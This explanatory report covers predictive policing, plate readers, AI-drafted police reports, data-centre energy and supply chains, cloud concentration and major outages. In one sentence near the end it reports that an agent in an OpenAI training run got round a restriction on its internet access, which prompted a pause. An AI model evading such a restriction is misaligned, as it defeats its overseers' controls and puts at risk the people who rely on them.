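Place-based crime forecasting suggests where officers should patrol. The software divides a map into boxes, often about 150 metres across, and estimates the risk of crime in each. Police then spend spare time in the boxes with the highest scores. PredPol, the best-known program, adapted a formula that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks, because one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. A simple version is:

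λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in a box at time t, and μ is the box's long-run rate. The sum adds a term for each past crime, at time tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes each crime is expected to trigger, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The program estimates these values from past crimes.

Suppose a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary raises the expected rate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the risk doubles at first. After a week, half of the increase has gone.

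The formula uses recorded crime as a measure of all crime, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police catch 10 of them with ordinary patrols or 20 with extra patrols. If one district starts with slightly more arrests on file, the software sends the extra patrols there. The next month's record shows 20 offences in that district and 10 in the other, which seems to confirm the forecast even though both had 100. Hacker and colleagues give predictive policing as an example of a system that can entrench past discrimination in this way.

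Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this could happen in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which applied PredPol's published method to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The method would have sent police mainly to Black and poorer areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. It relied on victims' reports of crimes such as burglary, which depend less on where officers patrol. That weakens the loop but does not remove it, because people report crime less often in some areas than in others.

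### Forecasts on trial

The best evidence for forecasting comes from *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) by George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had a financial interest in PredPol. In Los Angeles, the researchers randomly chose each day whether officers received a map made by the algorithm or by a crime analyst. Trials there and in Kent, England, found that the algorithm correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm's forecasts were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

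In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a different model of property crime, developed by the research institute RAND, in some districts but not in others. RAND's 2014 evaluation of the experiment found no statistically significant difference in crime. The districts that used the forecasts did so in different ways and not always as planned, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The result therefore does not contradict the one from Los Angeles, but it shows that a forecast is of little use unless commanders know how officers should act on it.

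In 2023, the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, had produced for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Patrols probably did not prevent the other predicted crimes, because a police captain said the department had seldom, if ever, used the forecasts. But each forecast covers only a few buildings for a few hours, so even a good one would usually be wrong. The Markup's figure does not show whether an analyst would have done better, which was the comparison Mohler made.

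Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, acquired some of its technology and sells software that plans patrols. The EU has banned systems that predict whether a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not generally ban forecasts about places. Forecasting has therefore continued under other names, and buyers still have few independent trials to judge it by.

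### Plate readers and shared searches

A plate reader photographs passing vehicles, and a machine-learning model reads each number plate. The software checks the number against a list of stolen or wanted cars, and usually stores the time and place for later searches. The system can help police find a kidnapper's car within minutes. Whether plate readers deter crime is less clear. A randomised trial by Cynthia Lum and colleagues in two areas of Virginia, published in 2011, found that patrols with plate readers did not reduce crime in high-crime spots, though the police had only a few readers.

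The largest American network belongs to Flock Safety, which said in 2025 that it served more than 5,000 police agencies. Each agency chooses whether to share its data, but one that joins the national search can let thousands of others look up cars that passed its cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Some agencies had looked for people connected with protests. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

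Local rules give limited protection on such a network, because a town that forbids certain searches may have no practical way to check why an officer elsewhere looked up a plate number. An agency can also share its data more widely than it intended. University of Washington researchers reported in 2025 that the US Border Patrol had searched the data of some police departments in Washington State that had not knowingly given it access.

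The alerts can also be wrong. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a woman and four children, some of them handcuffed, face down in a car park after a plate-reader alert. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. The system had read the plate correctly, and officers could have seen the mistake by comparing the state and the type of vehicle.

### Police reports drafted by AI

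In 2024, the body-camera maker Axon launched Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in marked gaps and sign it. Police have good reason to want this, because officers can spend hours of a shift on paperwork.

*No man's hand* (2024), an early controlled study by Ian Adams and colleagues, did not find the claimed time savings. They randomly assigned officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One or to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to the time taken. Checking and correcting drafts may have used up any time officers saved on typing. Software has improved since then, so a department considering a current version would need to repeat the test.

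Police reports matter because prosecutors rely on them and officers may use them to refresh their memory before testifying, sometimes years later. A model can add a plausible detail that the officer fails to notice, or treat background noise as part of the incident. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried such software, it picked up the sound of a Disney film playing nearby and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Draft One did not normally keep its original draft, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires police to disclose that AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

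## Electricity, buildings, chips and minerals behind the systems

A police database, a fraud filter and a phone company's routing software all run on servers, computers that stay on day and night in buildings full of similar machines. The buildings need electricity and cooling, and the servers need chips that few factories can make. A service can therefore stop, or run short of equipment, for reasons unrelated to its software.

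### What one fraud check needs

If a bank's server draws 500 watts and scores 10 million card purchases a day, it uses 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) daily, or about four joules per purchase, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for less than half a second. Real figures vary widely, but a simple model of this kind needs little electricity. However, the bank needs that electricity every second of the day.

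The server turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which fans, chillers and cooling towers remove from the building. The building draws power from the regional grid and has batteries and generators as backup. The server's processor may come from one of a handful of advanced factories, and its power supply may contain gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. The table lists the tightest bottleneck at each level, with rough estimates of how soon its loss would affect a service already running.

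| Level | Narrowest point | How soon a loss would affect running services |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | The chillers of one building | Minutes to hours, as servers overheat |
| Building | A site whose software has no working copy elsewhere | At once |
| Grid connection | The lines and substations that feed one cluster of data centres | At once without batteries; hours or days later if generators run out of fuel |
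| Advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, with roughly 90% of the most advanced processors | Months or years, because installed chips keep working |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies that make nearly all of it | Months or years, and mainly for AI |
| Gallium | China, with about 99% of newly produced metal | Months or years, once stocks run out |

### Chips and minerals

The 90% figure for TSMC is an industry estimate. The company has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a Chinese blockade could disrupt it. Buying from its rivals would still leave a bottleneck, because all makers of the most advanced chips buy the machines that print the finest patterns from one Dutch company, ASML.

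High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix at 62% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21% and Samsung at 17%. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Ordinary fraud filters and dispatch programs don't use it, but the same three companies also make most of the world's ordinary server memory, and they have moved production towards the more profitable high-bandwidth kind. Demand for AI can therefore raise the price a police force pays to replace old servers.

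Gallium is mostly a by-product of turning bauxite into aluminium. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced 99% of the world's new low-purity gallium in 2024. Most processors are made of silicon and need little gallium, but gallium compounds are used in efficient power equipment and the radio amplifiers in mobile masts. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 for a year. Refineries elsewhere could also extract gallium, but adding the equipment would take time and would be worthwhile only if the price were high enough.

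A ban on chips or minerals would delay a payment network's repairs and expansion but would not stop the network immediately. The effect would grow as old equipment failed. An operator with a stock of spare parts could keep running much longer than one that orders them as needed.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

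These totals cover all computing, including email, video and company payrolls. By a rough calculation, AI used much less in 2024. The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would grow by about 530 TWh by 2030, with almost half of that, say 250 TWh, coming from servers with the specialised processors that AI uses. It expected these servers' consumption to grow by 30% a year, which multiplies it by about 4.8 over six years. That implies they used around 65 TWh in 2024, a sixth of the total, and would use about a third by 2030. The estimate leaves out their cooling and includes some work other than AI.

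Electricity use at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% across all data centres.

Stock exchanges, phone companies, emergency services and police forces use only part of this electricity, and the IEA's figures do not show how much. But these organizations often rent space in the same buildings as AI companies and compete with them for grid connections and transformers. Collins points out in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* that banks adopting AI also become more exposed to problems with electricity, water and chip supplies.

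Data centres are tightly clustered, which global shares don't show. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that northern Virginia had 13% of the world's data-centre capacity. Data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to the Electric Power Research Institute, and 22% of Ireland's in 2024, according to that country's statistics office. A company can open a data centre in two or three years, but new power lines usually take longer, so a region can run short of grid capacity even if the world has plenty of electricity.

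### Virginia's data centres leave the grid

A grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Operators have long planned for a power station to fail without warning, but they had less reason to expect a large group of customers to disconnect at once, as data centres in Virginia did on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, reconstructed the event with the data centres' owners. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes two automatic systems that each worked as designed.

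At about 7 pm, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The protection system disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then automatically reconnected it, since many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. This fault was permanent, and the system was set to try three times from each end of the line, which brought the total to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one made the voltage in the area dip for less than a tenth of a second.

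Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage dips, and most return to the grid when it recovers. But many in the area were also set to move to backup power if they detected three dips within a minute, and to stay there until a person reconnected them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total drop in demand was about 1,500 MW, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor.

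Power Magazine blames a lack of coordination between the two protection schemes rather than over-sensitive equipment. That explanation fits the 2024 event well. If the grid company had known about the counters, it could have allowed fewer attempts or spaced them out. Both schemes followed fixed rules and used no learned model.

The grid coped easily in 2024. Its frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another sudden loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss on 22 July 2026 was harder to explain by counting. A mechanical failure on one line in northern Virginia led data centres to drop 2,970 MW. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. In all, demand fell by about 3,800 MW,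 nearly 4% of PJM's total load. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

An official at PJM said the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. Their owners have reason to be cautious, because a voltage dip can damage or restart equipment that customers rely on. Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor faults, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Federal regulators have now ordered NERC to write binding rules for data centres. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM expects no requirement to stay connected through a dip before 2027.

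The grid in turn depends on computers, which operators use to forecast demand, direct power stations and find faults. *The Invisible Backbone*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how energy companies have added machine learning for jobs such as predicting which equipment needs maintenance. Engineers need working communications to restart the grid after a large blackout, but communications equipment itself needs power. Grid companies therefore keep batteries and generators at their control centres, and many have their own communications lines. Public mobile networks have less protection, and in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 many people lost their signal as the masts' batteries ran down.

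### What batteries and generators cover

When mains power fails, batteries keep a data centre running until its generators start. They usually last five to fifteen minutes at full load, and a diesel generator normally takes over in less than a minute. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning wheel, which stores enough energy to keep the power on while an engine starts.

Generators can run until they run out of fuel or break down. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. After that they need deliveries. A supplier can easily refill one data centre after a local fault, but in a regional blackout, hospitals, phone companies and water works will all need diesel from the same few tankers, and roads may be blocked.

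A data centre's backup power covers only that building. If a bank's servers have three days of fuel but the phone mast near a shop has a two-hour battery, card payments in the shop may fail once the battery runs out. Similarly, an emergency control room with its own generator may not receive calls from people whose local masts have lost power.

Cooling needs separate protection. Chillers use so much power that operators often don't connect them to the backup batteries, so in an outage cooling pauses until the generators start. That pause is becoming more dangerous as servers get denser. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and almost all of that power becomes heat.

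### CME's markets stop in a building that never lost power

Backup power does little to help when a data centre's chillers fail, as they did at CME, the Chicago futures exchange. CME's computers are in Aurora, Illinois, in a data centre that it sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and has rented since. Before a freeze in November 2025, staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers. The cooling system became overloaded, CyrusOne said in a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. The temperature inside passed 38°C, although it was cold outside.

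CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 am Chicago time on 27 November, Thanksgiving, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, at 8:41 pm, CME announced that trading had stopped. The halt lasted over ten hours and affected futures on oil, gold, US government debt and much else. It came on a quiet holiday night, which limited the harm. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) quotes a London broker who said traders had few other places to go for the main products. Some turned to the underlying government bonds, but fewer people were trading them and prices were worse.

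CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because the information it had suggested a short outage. That decision was reasonable if the forecast was right. Moving a market is disruptive, and trading firms have spent years placing their computers close to the Aurora site. But an exchange that receives one optimistic forecast after another can end up waiting all night. Suppose a move takes three hours. If CME had committed to moving after two hours of downtime, whatever the engineers predicted, trading would have restarted after about five hours. The drawback of such a rule is that the exchange moves unnecessarily whenever the repair succeeds just after the deadline.

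This was a human mistake with ordinary machinery, and no account of it mentions a learned model.

### A battery fire in Daejeon

In South Korea, backup batteries caused the failure. On 26 September 2025, workers were handling lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses computers for many government departments, when one caught fire. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire destroyed 384 batteries and took firefighters nearly 22 hours to put out completely.

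The government lost 647 systems, 436 of which served the public. The Independent reports that this was nearly a third of the government's systems and that the 119 rescue service could no longer track locations. The fire directly damaged only 96 of the systems. Officials switched off the rest, about 85%, because the cooling had stopped working properly and the servers might have overheated, a vice minister explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*.

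Restarting those was much easier than replacing the rest. The government expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 damaged systems, according to *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025). None of the 96 had standby servers elsewhere, according to data from a lawmaker's office reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Officials had said that more than 60% of systems had daily backups, but a backup only preserves data, and a system still needs a working server to run.

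A year later, state auditors found that the contractor had illegally passed the work to two unlicensed firms, which did not turn off the power to the battery rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Five months before the fire, the fire service had planned to inspect the building, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the centre's first estimate. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the agency already knew that lithium batteries in computer rooms could cause fires, and the fire began during work to move them. As at CME, the cause was physical work on the building, not software.

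### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

A standby server in another building, which would have helped in Daejeon, may not help in a war. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon confirmed the strikes in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). The strikes disrupted services used by banks and governments, among others, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

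Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers that had spread their software across two zones could still lose both. Customers with copies in another country were better off. Amazon later said many customers of its Bahrain region were already running their software from other parts of the world.

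Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that, at the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. Some services cannot move abroad, because some countries require banks or police forces to keep their data at home. Such a rule can protect privacy and national control, but in a small country it may leave every copy of the data within range of the same attack.

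### Efficiency, flexible demand and new sites

Technology companies can reasonably reply that computing is rapidly becoming more efficient. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

But people are also giving AI harder tasks. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) warns that demand for computing may grow faster than efficiency. Even in the IEA's high-efficiency case, data centres use about 970 TWh of electricity in 2035. That is over 15% less than in its main projection, but twice the 2025 figure.

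Flexible demand may help relieve a crowded grid, because the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year. A data centre can agree to use less power in those hours in return for an earlier connection. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76,000 MW of new demand if those customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% at the right times. The study did not test whether data centres would manage this, but a small trial in Phoenix that year offers some evidence that they could. Software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI processors by 25% for three hours while keeping their performance within agreed limits.

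A company can pause the training of an AI model until the evening, but a bank can't delay card payments that long, and emergency calls can't wait at all. The operators of a data centre that houses all three need to know which servers they can slow down, and they have to return the site to full power gradually. NERC wants grid operators to agree the pace with large customers in advance, because the sudden return of 1,500 MW of demand could disrupt the grid as much as its loss.

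New sites outside the crowded clusters would relieve local grids too. Some developers in the United States plan to build their own gas power stations instead of waiting for a grid connection, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Gas turbines are already in short supply. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that such plants have difficulty following AI's rapid swings in demand, so developers are installing large batteries beside them.

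Those batteries could also support the public grid when demand is high. The IEA expects data centres to have 20,000 to 25,000 MW of battery capacity by 2030. After Daejeon, their owners have good reason to keep the batteries well away from the servers.

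## Who controls the shared cloud, software and AI models

The companies that own many of these data centres also run much of the software inside them. When a bank rents computers from Amazon, or a police force uses Microsoft's email, the supplier can change the software, often without asking. It can also withdraw the service, by choice or because a government orders it to. It may be able to see the data, and a court can sometimes force it to hand the data over.

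How much each power matters depends on the product. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' own computers, so withdrawing it would leave those computers working but less protected, while a bad update can stop them at once. The developer of an AI model usually runs it on servers it controls and receives whatever the customer sends. The developer can also alter the model without causing an outage, which can also cause the silent degradation that Shelby describes in lending. Many developers offer dated versions to avoid this, but a customer can keep using one only until the developer retires it.

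### How concentrated the cloud market is

Amazon had 26% of the world's cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX/xAI 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, according to Synergy figures in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

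Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. For the cloud the calculation is:

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 1,342

The other 24% belongs to smaller companies. If none of them has more than 2%, they add at most 48 to the index, so it is between 1,342 and 1,390. American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above that.

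Estimates of how concentrated the cloud market is vary by research firm. Omdia put the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 32%, 22% and 11% for the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of all companies' market shares, and these three contribute 1,629 to it. Synergy's figures for the same quarter were 29%, 20% and 13%, which contribute 1,410. The three companies' contribution has since fallen to 1,293 by Synergy's figures, but this doesn't mean that banks have become less dependent on them. About a third of the market is now AI services, so Amazon's share can fall because AI companies are growing, even if no banks leave.

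National markets can be more concentrated than the world market. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending. Those two shares alone put the concentration index at 1,800 or more. The Treasury found that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four providers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*).

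These figures also leave out a lot of shared software. Of the four outages in the table below, only Amazon's began in the market they measure. CrowdStrike sells security software, Cloudflare mainly carries and filters web traffic, and Microsoft 365 is a finished office product.

| Outage | What went wrong | Did the supplier try the change on a few users first? | Role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
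| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A settings file crashed Windows | No | The product uses learned models, but ordinary code caused the crash |
| Amazon, 20 October 2025 | Automation deleted an address | There was no new release; the flaw was already in the system | None |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file was too long for the program that loaded it | No | The file listed inputs for a learned model |
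| Microsoft, 12 November 2026 | A flaw from July froze servers under heavy load | Yes, over several weeks | None |

### CrowdStrike's settings file

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for intruders. It runs in the core of Windows, where it can detect attacks that an ordinary program would miss, but an error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it files that describe new kinds of attack.

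CrowdStrike's Falcon file of 19 July 2024 targeted attackers who abuse the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data, The Hacker News (2024) reports. The file had 21 fields to check, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also set up for 21 values. SecurityWeek quotes the company's admission that a specific test was missing.

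CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many affected computers crashed whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair them one by one. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the crash hit about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of Windows machines. That percentage understates the damage, because hospitals, airlines and banks are the sort of customers that buy this protection. Linux and Mac computers kept working because they don't use the file. Some customers had chosen to run an older, proven version of Falcon, but that choice didn't apply to the settings files. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and letting customers delay them.

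### Amazon's missing address

Amazon's outage began in its Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database used by many customers and by Amazon's own services. Its DNS entry changes constantly as servers come and go, so software handles the updates. According to the company's report, one program made lists of current addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them. Amazon ran three so that updates would continue if one failed.

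On the night of the outage, one copy of the software was running unusually slowly and installed an old list just after another copy had installed a newer one. The faster copy then deleted old lists, including the one now in use. That left the directory with no address for the database, and the software could not repair the entry by itself.

Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual servers, which relies on the database, had built up a backlog, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain lost access to their banking apps, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. A fault in Virginia can reach Britain partly because Amazon runs some worldwide functions from there, such as changes to customers' access rights. A company that picks a London region may still depend on Virginia for those functions.

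### Cloudflare's oversized file

Visitors to about a fifth of the world's websites connect through Cloudflare. One of its services estimates how likely a request is to come from a bot, an automated program. A machine-learning model makes the estimate from a list of traits, and Cloudflare sends a new list to its whole network every five minutes because bots change tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on a database, and a query that built a list of traits began to return duplicate entries. The list more than doubled. The program that loaded it had room for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so normally used, and it crashed when the list went over that 200-trait limit. Visitors to many websites saw error pages.

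The ordinary code around the learned model failed when its input file was too long. The model itself had not misjudged anything, so it would be wrong to blame "AI". Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away real people.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so each five-minute update could contain either a good list or a bad one. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had restored an earlier file.

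Cloudflare had good reason to update quickly, but a check could have rejected any list twice as long as the last one. A similar check would have helped in February 2026, when a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew the routes to about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Reviewers who investigated the loss of British police records had recommended the same kind of limit on mass deletions.

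### Microsoft's latent defect

Microsoft was more careful with the change that caused its November 2026 outage. In July it began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a flaw that could make tasks queue for the same resource until the server froze. Microsoft released the fix over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months. Its load tests had used weaker machines that were less prone to the problem, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

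On 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched to the gateway that also serves Microsoft's email system. This was a routine precaution, but it added traffic when nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were already out of service. As American demand peaked, some servers froze and the system sent their users to other servers.

This outage spread because the remaining servers had to take on the work of those that stopped. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60% of capacity. With 14 out of service, the rest run at about 70%. If another 30 freeze, the remaining 56 would have to run at 107%, so they fail too. In Microsoft's case, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not, because of what the company called "a separate issue".

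A staged release catches faults that appear quickly, but this one appeared only under a rare combination of conditions. It was also harder to undo because Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains. Restarted servers froze again because waiting requests overwhelmed them. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a correction, restart it again and put it back, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

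Microsoft's email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Its system normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, so the company extended the limit to 48. It found no business messages permanently lost. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and that AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably read users' Microsoft mail. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). That figure is hard to check because people did some of the delayed work the next day.

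Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller groups that fail separately, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Such divisions can fail, though. In 2020, a flaw in Microsoft's release system sent an update to every stage at once, including the customers who should have received it last, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

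### When a supplier withdraws a service

Engineers try to end an outage as fast as they can, but a deliberate withdrawal of service lasts until the supplier, or a government with power over it, reverses the decision.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from their company email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. Microsoft, an American supplier, had applied European sanctions in India, where they have no legal force.

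The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court as a whole. The court nevertheless decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, evidently because it had concluded that its other accounts could also be cut off.

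Withdrawals of AI models have so far affected a different group of users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from its ChatGPT app, but brought one back for paying users within days after they complained. Businesses that had connected their own software to the older models could keep using them. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model was suspended for about 18 days, which affected people and firms that had built their work around it. They could switch to another model, but would first need to check that it handled the same instructions safely.

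OpenAI's September 2026 announcement sounded broader. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access. News reports treated this mainly as a pause in training, which would affect OpenAI's researchers first. Customers would notice only if a product they already used lost its tools.

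Card-fraud filters, telephone routing and most dispatch software don't need a general-purpose model from either company, so these episodes did not threaten them. A call centre that relied on such a model to translate emergency calls would be at risk, because it could not wait 18 days.

### What a supplier can see

Customers can encrypt data before they store it in the cloud, but most services have to decrypt it to process it. Anyone who gains control of the service may then be able to read it.

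In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people with consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for those accounts, but it also opened the email of governments and businesses because the email system's developers wrongly assumed that shared software checked what each key was for (Microsoft, 2023). The group read the work email of senior American officials who dealt with China, without having to break into their departments' own computers. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel, blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and concluded that the intrusion should never have happened.

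The US State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed activity logs than many customers had. Microsoft later made such logs more widely available. Until then, some customers could not have checked for themselves whether anyone had read their email.

Governments can also get data by legal means. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a US company to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent, but said this had never happened. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the encryption keys themselves, though the supplier can then do less with the data.

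### Do large suppliers fail less often?

The main argument for shared suppliers is that they run these systems better than their customers could. A large provider has specialists on duty all night, spare equipment and long experience of rare faults. A small bank that ran its own servers might well have more outages.

Suppose 100 firms each run their own system, and each system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. All 100 firms then move to one supplier that fails on 0.2% of days.

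| | 100 separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Firms down on an average day | 1 | 0.2 |
| Days on which at least one firm is down | 63% | 0.2% |
| Days on which ten or more are down | About one in 13 million | One in 500 |
| Days on which all 100 are down | Almost never | One in 500 |

Every firm is five times better off with the shared supplier, so each has a good reason to move to it. Whether the public is better off depends on how harm grows with the number of firms down at once. If ten simultaneous failures do ten times as much harm as one, the shared supplier is also five times better for society. But customers of a failed bank can often use another card or shop elsewhere, and they lose that option when all the banks fail together. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of firms down. Separate systems cause an average of about 2 units of harm a day. The shared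 supplier takes down all 100 firms once in 500 days, causing 100², or 10,000, units of harm each time, so on that assumption it averages 20 units a day, ten times as much as separate systems.

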